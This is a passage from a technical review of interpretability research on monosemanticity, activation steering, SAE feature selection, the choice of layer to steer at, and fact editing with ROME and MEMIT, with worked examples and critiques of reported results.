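For example, if the threshold is 1, a Chinese feature with a strength f of 3 on Arabic text adds 2 to the penalty, while one with a strength of 0.5 adds nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of responses that unexpectedly switched to Korean was 3.45% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.73% with the penalty. Performance on other multilingual tests stayed about the same or improved.

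Deng and colleagues got better and more stable results when they applied the penalty to several layers instead of one. They point out that language features appear throughout a model, so changing only the final layer leaves the earlier ones untouched. When features are spread across layers, searching for the single most monosemantic layer may be the wrong approach.

Across these experiments, no depth is consistently best:

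| What the penalty does | Layers compared | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Separates activations for different texts (DecPO) | Single layers of two Llama-2-7B models | Middle layers for toxicity, very early layers for reframing |
| Keeps SAE features close to the original model's | Shallow, middle and deep layers of Gemma-2-2B | Layers near the output |
| Separates tokens within a text | First and second half of GPT-2 | Second half, by a small margin |
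| Suppresses SAE features for the wrong language | One layer or several | Several layers |

### Should training encourage or inhibit monosemanticity?

Yan and colleagues present their results as evidence against Wang and colleagues, but the two groups did very different experiments:

| | L2E | DecPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | First 10% of pretraining | Preference training of a finished model |
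| Models | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Llama, 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Target of the penalty | Single outputs far from their mean | Similar activation vectors for different texts |
| Location | Outputs of whole blocks | Activations inside one feed-forward block |
| Tests | Questions with fixed answers, such as science exams | Toxicity, reframing and sycophancy, judged by GPT-3.5 |

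Both methods could therefore work. Monosemantic neurons might hinder a model while it learns general patterns but help once it needs to separate good responses from bad ones. Alternatively, the gains from both methods might be unrelated to monosemanticity.

The two penalties aren't even opposites. Suppose a layer has four neurons and processes four texts. It could represent each text with its own neuron, or spread every text over all four:

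| Text | One neuron for each text | Spread over all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

In both arrangements, all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the DecPO penalty is zero. The highest Monosemanticity Score is 2.25 in the first arrangement and 0.75 in the second. L2E penalises high scores, so its penalty would be lower for the second arrangement. A model could therefore, in principle, keep both penalties low at once.

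*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that a unit is monosemantic only if it corresponds to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and if dividing it further would not improve the explanation. It treats other criteria as either inconclusive evidence or properties that make a unit easier to understand. By this standard, neither a low Monosemanticity Score nor high decorrelation is enough to establish whether training has changed a model's monosemanticity. To find out, researchers would need to intervene on individual units before and after training.

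Experiments on sparsity suggest that the effect on performance may be small in either direction. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports on models pretrained with an L1 penalty that keeps most feed-forward neurons inactive on any given token. Activations became sparse within about 1,000 training steps. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons didn't fire during a training step of about a million tokens, with no evident harm to the models' performance. When a neuron that is usually inactive does fire, it has a high Monosemanticity Score, so if such neurons seriously hindered learning, the penalty should have noticeably hurt performance. But a neuron can fire rarely and still be polysemantic, so this result is only indirect evidence.

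Jermyn and colleagues knew every feature in their toy models, so they could activate each one in turn and measure how each neuron responded. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed response. By changing the learning rate or starting the biases at negative values, they produced networks with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons but the same loss on their main task. The more monosemantic networks did better on another task that involved calculating absolute values.

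This suggests that monosemanticity need not hurt performance, and can even help, but the conditions were favourable. The networks in the main comparison had 1,024 neurons for 512 features, enough for each feature to have its own neuron. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the extra computation from the added neurons by making the networks sparse, performance became much worse. A layer of a language model probably has far more features than neurons, so making its neurons monosemantic could mean giving up some of those features.

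## At which layer should a model be steered?

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and needs no training, so researchers can compare many layers with little compute. They haven't found one best depth, and the best layer varies from prompt to prompt. Steering works only slightly better with SAEs that have clearer features. Successful methods for choosing a layer use the effects of steering or differences between activations, not monosemanticity.

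### Two ways to steer

Mean-difference steering starts from pairs of contrasting texts, such as a question followed by an answer that shows a personality trait and the same question followed by one that doesn't. At a chosen layer, researchers subtract the second text's activation from the first's and average the differences over all pairs to get a vector v. They then add v to the residual stream while the model processes a new prompt:

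h′ = h + αv

The constant α is the strength. Suppose a model's residual stream has only two coordinates, and two pairs of texts give these activations at layer 15:

| Pair | With the trait | Without the trait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (1, 4) | (4, −2) |

The mean difference is (3, −1). With a strength of 0.5, steering turns an activation of (2, 2) into (3.5, 1.5), which becomes the input to layer 16. A negative strength would push the model away from the trait. Activations differ between layers, so researchers usually calculate a separate vector for each layer they test.

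The second method sets an SAE feature to a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by passing an activation x through the SAE, replacing one feature's strength c with a new value α, and rebuilding the activation. They also add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature then stays the same:

x′ = x + (α − c)d

If the feature has direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 2, setting the strength to 5 adds 3d, or (1.8, 2.4). On a token where the strength is already 5, nothing changes. Other researchers instead add the same multiple of d to every token.

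Both methods add a vector to the residual stream and differ mainly in where it comes from. A mean difference includes anything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, whether or not the researchers intended it. An SAE feature doesn't require contrasting texts, and if it is monosemantic, it should add only one concept. This is the main reason to expect more monosemantic features to steer better.

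### Do clearer features steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs. They trained 30 for each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), using five designs and six levels of sparsity. All the SAEs for a model came from the same layer, slightly less than halfway through. Each SAE received two scores:

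- **Interpretability:** A language model described 1,000 of the SAE's features and used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. The score is the share of correct predictions.
- **Steering:** The researchers amplified each of 100 features while the model followed instructions. A language model rated the responses from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall.

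The researchers then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which use about 50 features per token, but slightly negative among those that use 520 or more. Sparsity may explain part of the overall correlation, since it can affect both scores. When Wang, Hu and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36.

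This is the most direct evidence on whether interpretability helps steering, but it compares whole SAEs, not individual features. It also can't show whether layers with clearer features are better to steer, because the study used only one layer per model.

### Input features and output features

One reason for the weak correlation may be that many clear features have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish between *input features*, which detect patterns in the text, and *output features*, which promote particular tokens. To tell them apart, they first apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and list the 20 tokens it favours most. They then calculate two scores:

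- The **input score** is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list.
- The **output score** measures how much the feature promotes the listed tokens. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If its probability is p and its rank in a vocabulary of V tokens is r, its value is (1 − r/V)p. The output score is the increase in this value over the model's ordinary prediction.

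Two features from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes the word "hair", and amplifying it to a suitable strength led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

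Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. This agrees with other evidence that late features are easier to describe by their effects than by their triggers. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

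A few features scored high on both, but these may be poor choices for steering because they often promoted words that usually accompany their main token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

To test whether output scores predict successful steering, the researchers counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in a short steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. In later layers, the average was about 0.8 for all features and again 1.1 to 1.4 for those selected by output score. Choosing a late layer therefore gives only part of the benefit of selecting features by output score.

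This test is partly circular, because both the output score and the measure of success depend on the same list of tokens. A fairer test comes from AxBench, a steering benchmark that uses the same three ratings as the study of 90 SAEs. It pairs each SAE feature with a written description of a concept, and a language model judges whether the concept appears in the response. The average scores for Gemma-2-9B were:

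| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench results | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

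The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench results. Compared with the researchers' own run, selecting features raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the averages for selected features leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting include all concepts.

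The table also shows how easily the apparent best layer can change. Layer 31 did better in the repeated run without selection, but layer 20 did better with the strictest selection shown. Layer 20 also did better in the original AxBench results, even though they used no selection. A comparison of layers can therefore depend on which features represent each layer and on details of the test.

### What happens after feature selection?

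Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest a different way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure how much the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens change:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

The sum covers the k most likely tokens. The researchers interpret a lower C as greater confidence, but for k above 1 it often means the opposite. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, C is 0.95. If the model becomes more confident and the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.05, C rises to 1.55. The mistake doesn't affect which features the researchers choose, because they pick those with the largest change in C in either direction.

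This method gave better average steering scores than the output score in all three models:

| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 53% over the output score, but the scores in the table imply about 30%. Even 30% may be too high, because the researchers tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best one.

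They then repeated the rank correlation and found almost no relationship between an SAE's interpretability and its gain from selection (−0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best. However, they measured the percentage gain, not the final steering score. If selection raises one SAE from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more interpretable one from 0.2 to 0.4, the first gains 200% and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. Interpretability therefore didn't predict the percentage gain from selection, but it could still matter for steering once researchers have selected the features.

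Jørgensen and Hansen provide evidence that a clear meaning can help if researchers identify it correctly. They matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active throughout posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere would get that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, choosing the steering strength separately for each feature.

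With labels from several of the sites, the features scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but prompting worked better. The pipeline also removed features with low output scores, though this made only a modest difference. Steering already worked surprisingly well with features chosen only because their activity matched a tag.

Inaccurate labels may therefore explain some of the earlier failures. If a baseball feature is labeled "statistics", steering with it may produce text about baseball and still get a concept rating of zero. The new labels were also simpler, which improved the scores for prompting too. But the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so simpler labels can't account for the whole improvement.

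An SAE may also split one concept into several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including them too. A monosemantic feature can therefore steer poorly on its own, because it represents only part of the concept.

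### Can researchers predict side effects?

Because features in superposition overlap, steering towards one concept can disturb others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether researchers can identify the features with the worst side effects before steering with them. Duan measured two properties of 300 features in each of four models. *Stability* is high if a feature changes the model's output in the same direction in different contexts. *Collateral spread* is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

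Duan then trained a simple model to predict these properties from statistics such as how often a feature fires, how close its direction is to those of other features, and how strongly it affects the output tokens directly. In a final test on new contexts, features that the model predicted to be clean compared with those it predicted to be messy as follows:

| Model | Steered layer | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
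|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.17 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.22 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The predictions helped in every model, but they helped with both properties only in GPT-2 small. The most useful statistic in GPT-2 small was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its nearest neighbours, as the theory of superposition would suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature's direct effect on output tokens best predicted collateral spread.

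Duan didn't include an interpretability score among the predictors, so we don't know whether clearer features have fewer side effects. The study also steered only one layer in each model, so the differences in the table could come from the models, the SAEs or the depth of the layer.

### Does the best layer depend on the prompt?

Researchers usually choose a layer for mean-difference steering by trying every layer on a set of examples and keeping the one with the best average result. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) show that this average hides large differences between prompts.

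They used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, beliefs and risky behaviour. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-probability of the answer that matched the target behaviour minus that of the other answer. *Steerability* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven results. For example, if the difference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 2 at strength 1, and the points lie on a line, steerability is 1.5. A negative value means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

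The best layer to steer for a given question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These are upper limits, because finding the best layer required testing every layer on the question itself.

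Gadgil and colleagues use a small constructed model to show why the best layer can vary. Its activations have two coordinates, a and b. Between layers 1 and 2, they pass through a ReLU. The target behaviour has this score after layer 2:

score = 2a − 1 + s(b)

The function s(b) is 0 when b is 0, −3 when b is between 4 and 12, 0 when b is 16, and 3 when b is 20. The mean-difference vectors are (1, −6) for layer 1 and (1, 4) for layer 2. With a strength of 1, the four possible inputs give:

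| Input at layer 1 | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For the first and third inputs, b is negative at layer 1, so the ReLU removes any change to it. Steering there only increases a, which helps. Steering at layer 2 also raises b from 0 to 4, and the harm from this outweighs the benefit of increasing a. For the other two inputs, steering at layer 1 hurts because it lowers b from 16 to 10, while steering at layer 2 helps because it raises b to 20. For all four inputs, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering.

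In this example, each coordinate has the same meaning in both layers, so neither layer is more monosemantic. The best layer to steer depends on what the network does to the activation afterwards.

In practice, nobody knows the best layer for a new prompt in advance. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict it from a numerical summary of the prompt's text. They tested it with mean-difference vectors and with a second method, Learn to Steer (L2S), which generates a different vector for each prompt:

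| Model and type of vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean difference | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, mean difference | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

With mean-difference vectors, the network achieved about a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. Steering had the intended effect on 85% of questions in both models, up from 75% in Llama and 83% in Qwen. The method also improved steering in the newer Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers.

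Changing the vector mattered more than changing the layer. In both models, L2S at a fixed layer did better than a mean-difference vector at the predicted layer. Choosing the layer well can't fully make up for a vector that doesn't suit the prompt, though a bad choice of layer can still make steering fail.

### Steering several layers at once

Researchers can also add vectors at several layers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) tested all of them on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B.

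A full search was mostly unnecessary, because ranking layers by how well each worked alone and taking the top three came within 2.6 percentage points of the best set in every comparison. The most effective layers formed a band in the middle of the model, where the steering vectors pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya). Layers in this band can therefore often substitute for one another.

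Ranking layers this way still requires knowing the right answer to each question, so the researchers trained a network to predict the ranking from the prompt. They tested it on questions where the unsteered model gave the target answer a probability below 99%, since the others left almost no room for improvement. With three layers, the network achieved 93% of the gain from a full search in Llama and 66% in Aya.

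However, a simpler method did about as well. A classifier predicted whether "yes" or "no" was the answer that matched the trait, and each answer had its own fixed set of three layers. When both methods always used three layers, predicting a separate ranking for every question won only 4 of 12 comparisons in Llama and none in Aya. But finding the best two fixed sets took about 155 times as much computation. With equal computation, the fixed sets still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama.

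The best layer may therefore seem to vary between questions partly because some layers favour "yes" and others favour "no". This can't be the whole explanation. Nelwan and Wicaksono also steered each question with the best layers for another question that had the same answer. In all twelve settings they tested, this worked less well than using the question's own best layers.

The network's advantage over a fixed set of layers also depends on the model. In Llama, the network raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 26.3 percentage points, compared with 22.6 for the best fixed set chosen using the training questions. In Aya, the figures were 13.8 and 13.4.

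### Choosing a layer without trial runs

The methods above need many trial runs on labelled questions to find which layers work. Another approach needs less compute because it uses only the activations that researchers already have from calculating the steering vector. LayerNavigator, an earlier method of this kind, gives a layer a high score if activations with and without the target behaviour are well separated and the differences between paired activations point in similar directions.

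*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) scores a layer by how widely the differences are spread. The method standardises each coordinate and treats each pair's difference as a point. The layer's score is the length of the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. Without the standardisation, the two differences in the first example, (2, 0) and (4, −2), would give a score of 2.8. Adding the same vector to every point leaves the length unchanged, so the score does not depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector.

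A single vector should represent similar differences better, so preferring layers where the differences vary widely may seem odd. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score and LayerNavigator's measure of separation can rank layers in opposite orders, but the case for preferring greater spread rests mainly on experiments.

Those experiments covered six personality traits and five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose one, two or three layers in each model and steered them together, which gave 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. The main TOPOSTEER score did better in seven, did worse in seven and tied in one. A variant that first gives every difference the same length did better in ten, did worse in four and tied in one. The paper argues that LayerNavigator misses important information by ignoring the lengths of the differences, but the variant ignores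 them too and did better than the main score, so the spread of directions may be what matters.

The largest gains were in Qwen2.5-3B. For the trait of conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and steering there gave the target answer an average probability of 52%. The variant chose layers 33 to 35, near the end of the model, and reached 85%. In Qwen2.5-7B, every method, including one that chose layers at random, came within two percentage points of the unsteered model.

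Trial runs still gave better results overall. Nguyen and colleagues compared their main score, TOPOSTEER, with the network that Nelwan and Wicaksono trained to rank layers. The network reached an average probability of 81.3%, against 78.9% for TOPOSTEER, but it took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4, and the steered text was slightly less fluent.

### Finding a feature in one layer and steering in another

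Researchers can steer a model at a different layer from the one where they found the feature. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B using directions from an SAE trained on layer 50 of 80, but added them at layer 33. This can work because layers share the residual stream, so a direction may keep much of its meaning from one layer to another.

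The study steered models towards irrelevant concepts, such as cooking terms when the question was about organising a closet. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of its responses, in less than 1% for four smaller models, and never without steering.

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 33 because it gave better results and made the recoveries easier to interpret, but they acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could bias the study. A layer that makes recovery easy to observe also isn't necessarily the best one for controlling a model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process the change and possibly correct it. Those layers also have more chances to use the added vector.

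### What do the successful methods use?

None of the methods in these studies chooses a layer by its monosemanticity. They use other information:

| Method | What determines the choice of layer |
|---|---|
| Testing every layer | The average effect of steering on labelled examples |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The prompt's text, after training on the best layers for other prompts |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | The prompt's text, after training on the effect of each layer on other prompts |
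| LayerNavigator | How well activations separate and how consistently the differences point one way |
| Nguyen and colleagues | How widely the differences are spread |

The methods for selecting SAE features are similar. The output score and the change in token probabilities both measure how a feature affects the model's predictions. Matching features to tags comes closest to using monosemanticity, because it favors features that respond to one topic and little else, but Jørgensen and Hansen used it to choose features within two layers they had already picked.

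Monosemanticity could still be related to which layer is best to steer, but the evidence on depth doesn't suggest a simple link. SAE features that promote particular tokens are most common in the last third of Gemma 2's layers, while mean-difference vectors for personality traits worked best in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya. Different steering aims may explain this difference. Making a model mention hair requires promoting a few tokens, which late features do directly, but making it answer like a conscientious person may require changing concepts that later layers then turn into words.

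A direct test would measure how monosemantically each layer represents a particular concept, steer towards that concept separately at each layer, and check whether monosemanticity predicts how well the steering works. It should also compare choosing a layer by its monosemanticity with simply choosing one near the middle, since the measure would be of little practical use if it didn't lead to better steering.

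## At which layer should a fact or a neuron be edited?

An edit changes something already in the model, such as a neuron's value, the strength of an SAE feature or the weights that produce a fact. Researchers can edit facts well at a wide range of early and middle layers, and using one fixed layer for every fact usually works almost as well as using the best layer for each. They choose layers by how much a change there affects the answer. The most successful edits alter a pattern across many neurons, so individual neurons don't have to be monosemantic.

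### Do neurons control what they seem to represent?

If a neuron represents years, changing its value should change how the model handles years. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests this in GPT-2 XL, using the neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for Bills and colleagues.

Many descriptions of neurons were inaccurate. Even when a description had a high explanation score, the neuron fired on average on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted it, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to words like "drastic" and "enormous". Another, described as responding to days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on".

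The researchers then chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which covered 27% of all the descriptions. They wrote two tasks for each concept and intervened as follows:

1. Take a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the model on a second prompt that differs only in the concept, such as "The year after 2000 is", and record the neurons' values.
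3. Run the first prompt again with the recorded values in place of its own.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the one for the second prompt, in this case 2001.

They repeated this for 256 pairs of prompts per task, swapping between 1% and 100% of the neurons. They selected the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, by how selectively they fired on the concept's tokens in the test prompts, or at random.

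On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones, with number neurons the only exception. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better, so the failure is partly due to the descriptions. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all the neurons in that layer. This suggests that selective neurons can have a real influence, but they were chosen using the test prompts and may respond to other things on other prompts.

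Even these effects required changing large groups of neurons. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so 20% of a layer is 1,280, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. Neurons in the middle and later layers had an effect only when the researchers changed several consecutive layers together. Single neurons can affect broader properties. Ablating a French neuron made Pythia models worse at French, but the effect was tiny in the largest model.

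Attempts to edit facts through a few neurons have also done badly. The Knowledge Neurons method uses gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to a fact, then alters their output weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested it on GPT-2 XL by trying to insert false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edits, the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 28.7% of cases, up from 22.2%.

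### Replacing SAE features

SAE features allow smaller edits. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Alice and Bob visit a shop, Alice hands over a snack, and the model should name Bob as the recipient. The researchers wanted to make the model behave as though the sentence had mentioned Vanessa instead of Bob.

They ran Pythia-410M on both versions and recorded the strengths of the SAE features at each token. They then ran the original again and changed the residual stream x in one layer:

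x′ = x + Σ (c̄ − c) f

Here f is a feature's direction, c is its strength in the original sentence, and c̄ is its strength in the Vanessa version. The sum covers only the features they chose to replace. This is the same calculation as setting a feature to a fixed value for steering, except that the value comes from another sentence.

To decide which features to replace, they ranked features by how much each brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa version, averaged over 50 examples. They measured the remaining difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

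At layer 11 of 24, replacing SAE features brought the predictions within a given KL divergence of the target with fewer replacements and a smaller total change than replacing principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity loss had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to be important for precise edits. But too much sparsity can make an edit less complete, because the sparsest SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately and couldn't bring the predictions as close to the target.

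Cunningham and colleagues repeated the experiment at layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23. They show the results only as graphs and don't discuss which layers are easiest to edit. They compared interpretability across layers in a different model, Pythia-70M, so that comparison can't show whether edits work better in layers with more interpretable features.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

The edits so far last only while the model processes one prompt. To change a fact permanently, researchers usually alter weights, which requires deciding where. Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing for this purpose. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

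1. Run the model normally, record its activations, and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its normal value. The more the probability recovers, the more that activation contributes to recalling the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

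Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recognise the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They also suggested that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) edits a fact by changing the second matrix of one feed-forward block. This matrix, W, converts the neurons' activations into the block's output, and ROME treats it as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. The value v is an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by gradient descent, with a penalty on other changes to how the model describes the subject.

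ROME then changes W so that the key produces the new value exactly:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it reduces the harm to existing facts. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k has length 1. The output for another subject with key k′ then changes by (v − Wk)(k · k′). If the two keys are perpendicular, the edit has no effect on the other subject, but if k · k′ is 0.3, the other subject's output changes by 30% as much as the edited subject's.

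A good edit therefore requires the subject's whole activation pattern to be distinctive, whether one monosemantic neuron or a thousand polysemantic ones produce it. In this simple case, if all keys have length 1, the share of the change that spills over is exactly one minus the feature decorrelation between the two keys. Researchers can learn little about single neurons from that measure, but calculating it for the relevant subjects might help them predict an edit's side effects.

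ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in essentially all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down slightly from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and results on rephrased questions were best at layer 18. These locations roughly match the average results of causal tracing.

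### Why MEMIT edits several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the damage accumulates. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. For each layer it edits, it calculates this change to the matrix:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys for the new facts, and R contains the differences between the desired and current outputs. C₀ represents existing knowledge, and researchers choose its weight. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new output to match the desired output exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over new and old facts. For example, if there is a single key of length 1 and C₀ is 0.25 times the identity matrix, MEMIT makes 1/1.25, or 80%, of the desired change.

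MEMIT spreads the edit over layers 3 to 8 in the 28-layer GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. Causal tracing suggested that several feed-forward blocks contribute to recalling a fact, and earlier work had found that smaller weight changes do less damage. In GPT-J, MEMIT aims for a sixth of the required change at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8, where it aims for all the rest. It recalculates the activations after editing each layer, so later edits can partly make up for any shortfall.

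After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the results were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Rephrased question | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Editing more layers improved all three kinds of result, while editing late layers worked considerably worse. Meng and colleagues interpret this as support for causal tracing. But after a late layer, attention has few layers left to carry the new information from the subject to the end of the prompt, so late edits could work poorly regardless of where the model stores the original fact.

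### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

On average, tracing and editing results both favour the middle layers, but this doesn't show that tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J already recalled correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as in layers 16 to 20.

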